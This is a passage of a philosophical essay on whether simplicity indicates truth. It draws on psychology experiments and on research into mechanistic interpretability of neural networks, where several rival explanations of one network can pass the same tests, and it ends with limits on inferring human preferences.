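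An obvious candidate for such a source is the convenience of simple hypotheses, which are easier to remember, work with and explain to other people. If we preferred them only for this reason, we would be in much the same position as the aliens who avoid the forests.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo studied the preference for simpler explanations directly in four experiments published in 2007. She described an alien with two symptoms, which could be explained either by one disease that causes both or by two diseases that each cause one. Lombrozo counted the explanation with fewer causes as simpler, and people preferred it when other things were equal. She also told some participants how common the diseases were, so that the simpler explanation could be the less probable one.

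The simpler explanation can be the less probable one. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 aliens have the single disease and 300 have each of the others. If the diseases occur independently, about 90 in every 1,000 will have both of the others, so two diseases are more probable than one by 9 to 5. Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionately strong evidence of this kind before they favoured the more complex explanation. Some who chose a simple but improbable explanation later overestimated how common its cause was. But people could overcome their preference for simplicity when the information clearly supported two diseases.

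Like an optometrist's test, these experiments compare people's judgments with a right answer, which we can work out from the frequencies. People gave simplicity more weight than it deserved, but the same frequencies allow us to correct the mistake. The experiments concern only one kind of simplicity, the number of causes, so they don't show whether people also give too much weight to elegant laws or to equations with few parameters.

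The habit of expecting one cause rather than two may also work well outside the laboratory. If each disease affects one alien in 100, two independent diseases will occur together in one alien in 10,000, so the single disease is 100 times as probable. Most serious illnesses and mechanical faults are rare, so people with this habit will usually be right about them. Lombrozo's results fit the idea that people use simplicity to estimate prior probabilities when they lack clear information. If the habit developed because causes are usually rare, its origin gives us a reason to trust it when causes are rare and to distrust it when they are common.

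Evolution provides less reassurance about the harder cases, because it could favour true beliefs only where false ones made a difference to survival. Suppose some of our ancestors expected ripe fruit to be sweet, while others expected it to be sweet until the year 2100 and bitter afterwards. Both groups would have eaten the same fruit and left the same number of descendants. So if natural selection favoured the first expectation, it wasn't because that expectation is true of the years after 2100. A simpler expectation might be easier for a brain to produce, but that has no obvious connection with how fruit will taste.

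A critic who uses an evolutionary account of our ancestors to debunk our expectation that fruit will stay sweet has to rely on similar expectations himself. He assumes that natural selection worked in the unobserved past as it does in the populations biologists have studied, and rejects contrived hypotheses on which it worked differently. If he distrusted every preference for the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence, he would have no reason to believe his own account. He is even worse off if he attacks our belief in the ordinary world, because if Descartes's demon produces all our experiences, there may never have been any ancestors.

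As Eric's case shows, the critic's difficulty doesn't prove that simplicity is reliable. But if he has to give up his account of evolution, he loses his evidence that simplicity is unreliable and can only demand proof that it is reliable, as a sceptic would.

A narrower debunking argument avoids this problem. Someone might believe that there is no ether because Einstein's theory is simpler than Lorentz's. Both theories make the same predictions, so being right about the ether can never have helped anyone survive, reproduce or predict the result of an experiment. A critic can point this out without giving up any of his evidence, because he can still trust simplicity in biology, where competing theories make different predictions. The believer can answthat a preference which works for testable theories probably works for untestable ones too, just as we trust our eyes when we look at planets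 nobody has visited. But a spacecraft could visit a planet and show that we had seen it wrongly, and nothing could do the same for the ether. The critic has given the believer a reason to be less confident, though he hasn't shown that she is wrong.

### Whether premise 4 passes its own test

Premise 4 of the argument against relying on simplicity is that a standard justifies no belief if nobody can check it independently. People who find this plausible are presumably using their judgement of particular cases as their standard, such as the case of the witness who vouches for his own honesty. To check independently whether such judgements lead to correct principles, we would need a list of correct principles compiled without using those judgements. Nobody has such a list, just as nobody has Lycan's list of hypotheses known to be true without any appeal to simplicity. So if premise 4 is true,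 nobody is justified in believing it.

This doesn't make the premise false. If an islander tells us that nobody on his island ever has good grounds for what he says, he may be right, but we shouldn't believe it on his word. Similarly, the argument against simplicity might have a true conclusion even though nobody could justifiably accept that conclusion on the basis of premise 4.

A critic could reply, as Koon's error theorist does, that he needn't believe the premise himself and is only showing defenders of simplicity that their own standards conflict. But this reply works only if they accept premise 4, and most of the defenders discussed so far reject it. The critic has to show that they are committed to it anyway, perhaps because they refuse to trust crystal-ball gazers who can't check their predictions without consulting the ball.

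Vavova describes two principles about when we can rationally keep a belief. Under the stricter one, we need good reason to think the belief is true. Under the other, we must give the belief up if we have good reason to think it is mistaken. She compares the first to treating beliefs as guilty until proven innocent, and the second to treating them as innocent until proven guilty. If a "good reason" has to be independent of whatever is in question, the stricter principle, like premise 4, rules out everything we learn through our senses.

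The more lenient principle is enough to explain why we don't trust the crystal-ball gazer. What we know about glass and about how such predictions turn out gives us positive reasons to think she is mistaken. The same principle explains why a man should doubt a belief about American presidents once he learns that a hypnotist gave it to him. So defenders of simplicity can reject the gazer's predictions and the hypnotically induced belief without accepting premise 4.

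The lenient principle also meets its own standard, since we may keep believing it until someone gives us good reason to think it is mistaken. But if the critic replaces premise 4 with this principle, he can no longer rely on premise 3, because the lack of an independent check isn't evidence of error. He has to find cases in which simplicity misleads us, as Lombrozo did, or show that a particular use of simplicity has no connection with truth.

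## How one neural network can have several mechanistic explanations

Lombrozo could show that people gave simplicity too much weight because she decided how common the aliens' diseases were. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have an even bigger advantage, because they can read every number inside a network, change any of them, and run it again as often as they like. Even with this access, they often find several explanations of the same network that all pass their tests.

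### What a mechanistic hypothesis claims

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number, called its activation, that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network gives the right outputs. Nobody chooses how the network will produce those outputs, so a researcher can know all the weights without knowing what any neuron is for.

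Suppose a network has learned the function XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Perhaps one neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the network outputs 1 when only the first neuron is on. This is a *mechanistic hypothesis*, a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part computes. The parts and connections that supposedly produce the behaviour are a *circuit*.

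### Running a circuit alone and swapping activations

One test of a circuit is to switch off the rest of the network and see whether the circuit still gives the same outputs. If g(x) is the network's output for input x, S(x) is the circuit's, and there are n inputs, then

$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. A circuit with an error of zero reproduces the behaviour perfectly. This tells us where the computation could happen, but not what each part computes.

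Researchers also do the reverse, removing the circuit to see whether the behaviour suffers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the two tests as measuring sufficiency and necessity. Removal can be misleading. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But the chosen neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, and replacing these with their values from other questions changed almost nothing. The model's performance depended on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

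Researchers test what part of a network computes by swapping activations between runs on different inputs. Suppose we think a neuron in the XOR network detects whether both inputs are 1. We run the network on (1, 0), record the neuron's activation, and paste it into a run on (1, 1). The neuron should now signal "not both" while the rest of the network still signals "at least one", so the output should change from 0 to 1. If the neuron merely copies the first input, which is 1 in both runs, the output should stay at 0.

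*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction. The XOR network has four possible inputs, so there are 16 ways to choose one to run and one to copy from. A hypothesis has a perfect score if it correctly predicts the output in all 16 cases for every part it describes.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

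In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether these tests make an explanation *identifiable*, meaning that exactly one admissible explanation fits best. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example was an XOR network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output.

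They found 85 different circuits in this network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. An interpretation of a circuit assigns every neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also chose two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for places in the network that matched them under swapping. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

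A second XOR network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and one of its neurons helps explain why there are so many. Interpreting an activation as "on" or "off" requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.777, this neuron is on for every input except (1, 1), but with a cut-off of 0.987, it is on only for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Even with the cut-off at 0.777, the neuron has two interpretations. It receives signals from two earlier neurons. The first is on unless both inputs are 1, and the second is on only when both inputs are 0. The later neuron might compute whether at least one of these is on, or it might just copy the first. The two interpretations disagree only when the first neuron is off and the second is on, which never occurs in normal use because both inputs would have to be 1 and 0 at once. But a researcher could set the two neurons to that combination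 directly and observe the later neuron's output, so this underdetermination is transient.

The swapping test seems to be much stricter. For the second network, the team tested all 56 XOR formulas in their search, and only four matched perfectly. These four are less different than they look. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both". Another is "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is", which is logically equivalent and applies to the same neurons with "on" and "off" reversed. The other two add a redundant step. No experiment could distinguish between the first two, but this is not worrying because they are two descriptions of the same thing.

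Anyone who counts rival explanations therefore needs to say when two of them are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a criterion for this and relates it to the similarity between networks' internal representations. However, some explanations of the second network disagree about location. Two different neurons could each be interpreted as computing "at least one input is 1", and reversing labels doesn't turn one neuron into the other.

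Méloux and colleagues then varied the networks' size and training. When they increased the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches under swapping rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the remaining circuits had many more interpretations. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers exhaustively, and found 3,209 working circuits there. If the earlier layers contain even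 one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Two explanations of how networks combine shuffles

Méloux and colleagues searched for rival explanations deliberately, but researchers have also found them without looking. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as some single shuffle, and we can undo any shuffle with another. Mathematicians call a collection of operations with these properties a group. Several teams have trained small networks to take two operations from a group and output their combined effect.

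Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such a network represents each operation as a matrix (a square grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and converts the product back into an operation. Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), recreated the experiment but concluded that the neurons check what happens to individual cards.

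For example, a neuron might test whether the combined shuffle takes card 1 to position 3. It receives one number that depends on where the first shuffle puts card 1, and another that depends on which position the second shuffle moves to position 3. If the two positions are the same, the numbers cancel and the neuron's activation is about zero. Otherwise, the neuron can activate and raise the scores of all the shuffles that *don't* take card 1 to position 3. With enough neurons like this, the correct shuffle gets the highest score.

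Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the dispute in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and found that all the networks they examined had the weight patterns each team had described. But Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the neurons multiply matrices, and the account by Stander and colleagues was compatible with many choices of weights, including some that would make a network fail.

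Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation. In the simplest case, the network uses five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, one for each card. Multiplying these points by a shuffle's matrix rearranges them just as the shuffle rearranges the cards, and each neuron handles one pair of points. So the weights involve matrices, but the neurons also track individual cards.

Stander and colleagues supported their card-checking account by intervening on their networks, and the results went in the direction they expected. But when Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network they knew worked differently, the results went in the same direction. The experiments therefore gave little reason to prefer the card-checking account.

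A better test came from asking what each explanation would allow someone to prove. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation to calculate a minimum accuracy for a network. The minimum is always valid, but if the explanation is wrong or incomplete it may be uselessly low. They ran the programs on 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards:

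| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Checking individual cards (Stander and colleagues) | 0% | not reported |
| Rearranging points (Wu and colleagues) | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4 per cent is an average of two very different groups. The third explanation guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. Many of the networks in the second group didn't fit the explanation, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined. They also warn that a guarantee of zero isn't strong evidence against the card-checking account, because they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a program.

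Their explanation also shows why networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another, a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had left open. On the new account, the first kind needs only 25 neurons, while the second needs at least 100.

For about half the networks, the evidence favoured an explanation that keeps both original teams' observations and adds how the neurons work together. It didn't show that one team was right and the other wrong. The underdetermination was transient, and researchers resolved it by studying weights that had been available from the start.

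### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

To swap the right activations, researchers need to know where a network stores each intermediate result. A single result may be spread across many neurons, so they often look for it with an *alignment map*, which translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researchers swap some of these coordinates between inputs, then use the map in reverse to turn the coordinates back into activations. A computer adjusts the map until the results of the swaps match the hypothesis as closely as possible.

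Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) considered what happens without this restriction. They proved that for *any* algorithm that solves a task, some alignment map makes the network respond to swaps exactly as the algorithm predicts, provided that:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as written sentences can.
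- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that a layer's activations contain enough information to identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do after the swap. By the third condition, some activations produce the corresponding output, and the map can supply them. The map's power is therefore enough to explain the match, whether or not the network uses the algorithm.

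The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps and tested them on held-out examples. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a coin to", where the right answer is "Anna". They tested an algorithm that determines the order of the names and then chooses one. With a flexible map, this algorithm achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy on language models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't do the task, so they didn't meet the theorem's last condition.

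Flexible maps sometimes failed. On a simpler task, one algorithm stayed around 50 per cent, perhaps because the maps weren't powerful enough. Linear maps came close to a perfect match on the sentence task only when the model was fully trained.

If a flexible map gives a perfect score whether or not a network uses an algorithm, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. A good score with a linear map is more informative, but relying on it requires assuming that networks store information in a way that linear maps can find.

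### Large language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but several teams published searches for alternatives in 2026. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the sentence task in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After finding one circuit, they searched for another, penalising any reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections but share only 96, and each chooses the right name every time. When the team repeated the search to get 20 circuits, the circuits averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

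Chen and colleagues say that these circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike the backup parts other researchers have found, which do little until the main parts fail. Their own figures cast some doubt on this. If the two circuits were independent, the model should still work without the first, because 1,193 of the second circuit's connections would remain. But without the first circuit, the model chooses the right name only 46 per cent of the time. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off.

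The test was also lenient, since a circuit passed if it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in the sentence. Using a different search method, the team compared this kind of test with a stricter one, which requires a circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The smallest overlap between any two circuits was 6 per cent under the lenient test and 34 per cent under the stricter one. So some of the alternative circuits probably pass only because the test is lenient.

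Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches with the same kind of word. Connections found with one kind of word also helped the models copy the others, and activations for common and rare words were interchangeable when swapped. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two rules that relied on different parts of the network, and their methods detected the difference.

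The opposite mistake is to assume that one task has one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model may process different examples of a task in different ways, and that standard methods can merge these into a single circuit. Similarly, in GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found three connections that seemed indispensable for the sentence task as a whole. When they separated the sentences by the order of the names, they found, for each group, good circuits that used none of the three.

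### Too little evidence or several pathways

Researchers may be unable to settle on one explanation because they have too little evidence. Someone who knows only a network's outputs, for example, can't tell how it produces them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks that all performed a task perfectly. The smallest group of components carrying the relevant information had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Swapping activations revealed these differences, so the underdetermination was transient.

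The other possibility is that a network really has several pathways, each sufficient on its own. No single pathway is then *the* mechanism, so more evidence won't identify one. But this needn't be underdetermination. If experiments show that two pathways both contribute in normal use and that either would be enough without the other, the evidence supports a single hypothesis, that the network has both.

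Researchers can test whether one pathway compensates for the loss of another by disabling each separately and then both together. In GPT-2, removing any one of three connections left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. So the model can compensate for the loss of one. To learn whether the remaining connections were already contributing or took over only after the removal, researchers would have to measure what they do in the intact model.

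Yavuz tested for alternatives more thoroughly on a smaller scale. To answer one riddle about *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the model on an easier question, who the main character is, and copied the activations of 12 neurons from that run into a run on the riddle. The model's answer to the riddle changed from Scar to Simba. The same method worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and riddle. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in each case. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

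This happened in 13 of 15 cases when the model was less confident and in 4 of 13 when it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The experiment shows that researchers can redirect a model in several ways, but it doesn't show that the model has several ways of reaching the right answer. Similarly, if either of two people could stop a car by standing in front of it, we wouldn't conclude that the car had two engines.

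Flexible alignment maps create a tie between explanations. More swaps of the same kind won't break it, because researchers can fit a new map to each new set of results. The tie is transient only if they can find out in some other way how networks store information.

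## Whether simplicity can choose between mechanistic explanations

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, researchers could choose the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue that simplicity should be one of the main criteria. They start from the dispute over how networks combine shuffles.

### Virtues for explanations of networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their criteria from philosophers of science and offer three measures of simplicity: parsimony, Kolmogorov complexity, and conciseness, which is the number of bits needed to write down an explanation. The last two can differ a lot. For example, a table of the first million square numbers is very long, but a short program can print it.

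They also want explanations to be "hard to vary", an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation H of the evidence E is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score

$$\log_2 P(E|H) - k(H) = \log_2\bigl(P(E|H) \times 2^{-k(H)}\bigr),$$

where *k*(H) is its complexity in bits. The right-hand side is the logarithm of the likelihood multiplied by a prior that halves with every extra bit, as in Solomonoff's method. So when two explanations have equal support, the simpler one gets the better score only because the formula gives it a higher prior.

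Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, so when they call simplicity a virtue, they assume it reliably indicates truth. For support they refer readers to a 2018 book by Schindler, and they also cite Swinburne, whose principle doesn't specify which kind of simplicity to prefer. They admit researchers haven't settled how to measure the simplicity of an explanation of a network. Their example from astronomy doesn't help much either. They contrast Ptolemy's epicycles with a "Copernican" system of ellipses, but the ellipses were Kepler's, and astronomers could prefer them because they predicted the planets' positions more accurately.

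Even good evidence from the history of physics might not apply to neural networks. Norton holds that an appeal to simplicity is only as good as the background facts it stands in for. One such fact is that trained networks often contain redundant parts, so removing one changes little. This gives researchers some reason to distrust the smallest circuit that works.

A complete list of the calculations a network performs is also an explanation of the network, and it is certainly true but not at all simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and agree that it is valid, but don't think it is good, because it compresses nothing. This is a reasonable judgement about understanding. In Lipton's terms, the list is as likely as an explanation can be and not lovely at all. Simplicity might still be a sign of truth when we compare two summaries of the list, but we need a separate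 argument for that.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate four methods by how well each takes the virtues into account. Clustering, which groups inputs that a network treats alike, does badly because it doesn't identify causes. Circuits do better, but are marked down because researchers usually study each one in isolation. Compact proofs, which Wu and colleagues used to turn explanations into guarantees of accuracy, do best. Jaburi has also worked on compact proofs. These ratings describe what each method selects for, and we have to look at cases to learn whether the selected explanations are true.

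### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a small network whose simplest explanation is wrong. The input X is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. We test a circuit by setting every node outside it to 0.

The circuit {A} always gives the right output, because with B at 0 the output equals A, which equals X. The circuit {B} works for the same reason, and {A, B} works because it leaves the network as it is. If we prefer the smallest circuit, we discard {A, B}, but {A} and {B} tie. No measure of simplicity that treats the two nodes alike can break this tie, because swapping the nodes gives exactly the same network. We could break it by inventing a language with a shorter name for A, but we would learn nothing about the network from that.

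The paper also claims that no preference that treats A and B alike can select a single explanation, which is slightly too strong. A preference for the *largest* circuit treats them alike and selects {A, B}. So Cora, who always believes the most complex hypothesis that fits, would choose {A, B}.

To find out whether she would be right, we can set one node at a time and compare the network's output with what each circuit predicts:

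| Experiment | Network's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, {A} is wrong half the time in two of the five experiments, so its average error is 0.2 when the experiments are weighted equally. {B} also has an error of 0.2, and {A, B} has an error of 0. Cora would therefore be right, though only by luck. If B hadn't been connected to the output, {A} would have been the better answer.

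{A} also fails when we set A to 0 while X is 1. The output stays at 1 because B is carrying the signal, as it does whenever X is 1. B has its normal value in this experiment, so the result avoids the objection that setting B to 1 while X is 0 puts the network in a state it never reaches in normal use.

Someone who proposes {A} may mean only that A is enough to produce the behaviour, which is true and compatible with B being enough too. The circuits are rival explanations only if each is claimed to be the whole mechanism. When researchers have observed only the behaviour, the paper recommends reporting that either pathway suffices instead of picking one.

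### Guarantees of accuracy

Compact proofs are another way to compare these circuits, because a researcher who writes one has to assume the worst about anything her explanation doesn't cover. If the explanation covers only A, she has to assume the worst about B. When X is 1, A is 1, so the output is right whatever B does. When X is 0, B might be 1 and make the output wrong. So {A} guarantees only 50 per cent accuracy, while {A, B} guarantees 100 per cent.

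*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the method on 151 small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. Each had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers found that the networks give larger numbers more weight and then copy the number with the most weight. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it.

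There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers. The table compares running a network on all of them with two shorter proofs:

| How the proof works | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every list | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
| Checks only lists with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Also relies on weight depending mainly on a number's size | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |

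The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter still but guarantees much less. Its guarantee also depends on the prover's skill. Without one mathematical technique for combining estimates, the guarantee falls to 34.9 per cent, although the network and the explanation are the same.

Some of the shortest proofs assume that only a number's size affects its weight. This is nearly true, but it leaves out small effects in the networks. Gross and colleagues conclude that more compact proofs are less faithful to a network's internals, so in these experiments, making an explanation simpler made it less accurate.

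They also compared different networks using the same kind of proof. The closer a network came to depending on size alone, the higher its guaranteed accuracy tended to be. In the kind of proof where this trend was clearest, it explained about 41 per cent of the variation. If the length of the proof is held fixed, a tight guarantee is therefore some evidence that an explanation is faithful.

This gives us a reason other than simplicity to believe the explanation. We can rely on the program's approximations, however long the proof is, because they passed its check against the network's actual weights. But the proof doesn't show that this is the only explanation, since others may support valid proofs too.

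Assuming the worst also makes the method hard to use on large networks. Small errors in different parts may cancel out, but a prover who can't show this has to assume that they add up. Gross and colleagues studied only one-layer networks. When they approximated several of a network's components separately, their estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude too high and the guarantee became trivial. So a largely correct explanation of a large network could produce a useless guarantee.

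### Shorter descriptions of activations

Researchers often study large language models with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list called a dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as French text or legal language. Researchers usually prefer descriptions that use fewer features at a time, which is a kind of parsimony.

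We can often reduce the number of features a description uses just by enlarging the dictionary. For example, a single feature for French legal language can replace separate features for French and for legal language. Suppose one dictionary has 1,000 features and needs five of them to describe an activation, while another has a million features and needs only three. Specifying one feature takes about 10 bits with the first dictionary and 20 bits with the second. The second description is therefore more parsimonious but less concise, since it takes about 60 bits compared with about 50 for the first, leaving aside how strongly each feature is active.

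Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed judging sparse autoencoders by description length for this reason. In their later paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that this discourages unwanted splitting of features, gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and makes the explanation unique. That is useful, but a unique shortest description needn't be the true one, since a heavier penalty on large dictionaries might select a different description that could also be unique. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that how to ensure the features affect what the model does next is still an open question.

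Attribution-based parameter decomposition is an early attempt to explain networks by compressing them. It divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. The weights determine what the network computes, so they seem a better place to look for mechanisms than a list of features that happen to be present. But if two ways of dividing the weights reproduce the network equally well, choosing the shorter one still requires a reason to think that networks have short descriptions.

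### Networks with built-in mechanisms

Researchers could look for a reason to prefer simpler explanations by studying networks whose mechanisms they already know. Tracr compiles human-written programs into transformer weights, and InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to use circuits chosen in advance. Researchers mainly use these networks to test whether a method recovers the built-in circuit, but they could also collect rival explanations that fit equally well and count how often the simplest one is correct.

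This would be an independent check of the kind that premise 3 of the argument against relying on simplicity rules out. A researcher who built a network can consult her design, just as the coin factory's staff could consult their records. The two-pathway network is a small example of such a check, and in that case relying on simplicity did not lead to the correct explanation.

The result, however, depends on which networks people decide to build. Suppose a researcher builds 90 networks with one pathway and 10 with two, and always accepts the smallest circuit that works. She will be right about 90 of them, but would have been right about only 10 if she had built them in the opposite proportion. People tend to write short, tidy programs, so the success of simple explanations on networks made with Tracr would be weak evidence about networks whose mechanisms nobody chose.

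Another option is to test a method on a network that has learned nothing. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which scientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis of its brain scans found a response. The paper describes a similar test on the language model BERT. The researchers trained a linear probe, about the simplest kind of explanation, to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The probe did better than guessing at every layer, but they could not statistically distinguish its accuracy at any layer from that of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probe's simplicity didn't prevent a misleading result, and the researchers noticed the problem only by comparing the probe with those on the random copies.

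### Training and simple functions

Perhaps the way networks learn makes simple mechanisms more likely. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), a preprint of the study that Sterkenburg discusses, Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether this bias explains why trained networks do well on new cases.

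Their networks took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, which makes 128 possible combinations and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. Networks with a strong bias towards simple functions did well when the function they had to learn was simple. Choosing the starting weights from a wider range weakened the bias, and the networks then did much worse on these functions. When the function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. So the bias helped when the function was simple, as we should expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

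The bias is towards simple *functions*, and a network's function consists only of its outputs. Rival explanations of the same network imply the same outputs. For example, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all output X, so the bias favours all three equally.

There might be a similar bias towards simple mechanisms, but we can't infer it from the bias towards simple functions. Suppose that during training, A and B each have an 80 per cent chance of learning to copy X, independently of each other, and otherwise stay at 0. The chance that only A learns is 0.16, as is the chance that only B learns, and the chance that both learn is 0.64. So two thirds of the networks that give the right outputs have both pathways, even though they all compute the same simple function. If the chance of learning were 50 per cent, only a third would have both. Whether training favours the smaller mechanism depends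 on facts like these, and researchers have to examine trained networks to find them out.

### Inferring what someone wants

Many researchers hope to build AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. People make mistakes, so such a system would have to infer both a person's aims and how competently he pursues them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that simplicity can't determine which combination of aims and competence is right, even if the system can predict his behaviour perfectly.

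Armstrong and Mindermann divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R describes how much he wants various things, and the planner *p* turns those wants into actions. The explanation fits his behaviour π when *p*(R) = π. A man who puts up an umbrella whenever it rains may want to stay dry and plan sensibly, or he may want to get wet and always do the opposite of what would achieve it. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, since there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour.

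One would hope that simplicity rules out the strange explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe three that are very simple:

- He wants nothing, and his planner just produces his behaviour.
- He wants only to do exactly what he does, and always succeeds.
- He wants only to avoid doing what he does, and always fails.

Their proof starts with the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the man's behaviour. Running this program produces that behaviour, and a few extra instructions turn it into any one of the three strange explanations. If those instructions take at most *c* bits, none of the three is more than *c* bits longer than the shortest explanation. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so the explanation on which he wants to stay dry is almost the same length as the one on which he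 wants to get wet. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages.

The proof alone doesn't show that simplicity will mislead us, because a few bits can matter a great deal. If the extra instructions take 10 bits, Solomonoff's weights make the longer explanation 1,024 times less probable. So if the sensible explanation is the shortest, simplicity might favour it strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't the shortest, but they present this as a conjecture. One of their reasons is that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a sensible explanation would have to specify by how much. But the behaviour contains the same intricacies, so every explanation that fits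 has to reproduce them, and the sensible one can be very long and still be the shortest.

Their better reason for the conjecture is that people disagree about which actions are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds when asked again. If so, the behaviour doesn't determine which explanation is sensible, and specifying that explanation may take extra information. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

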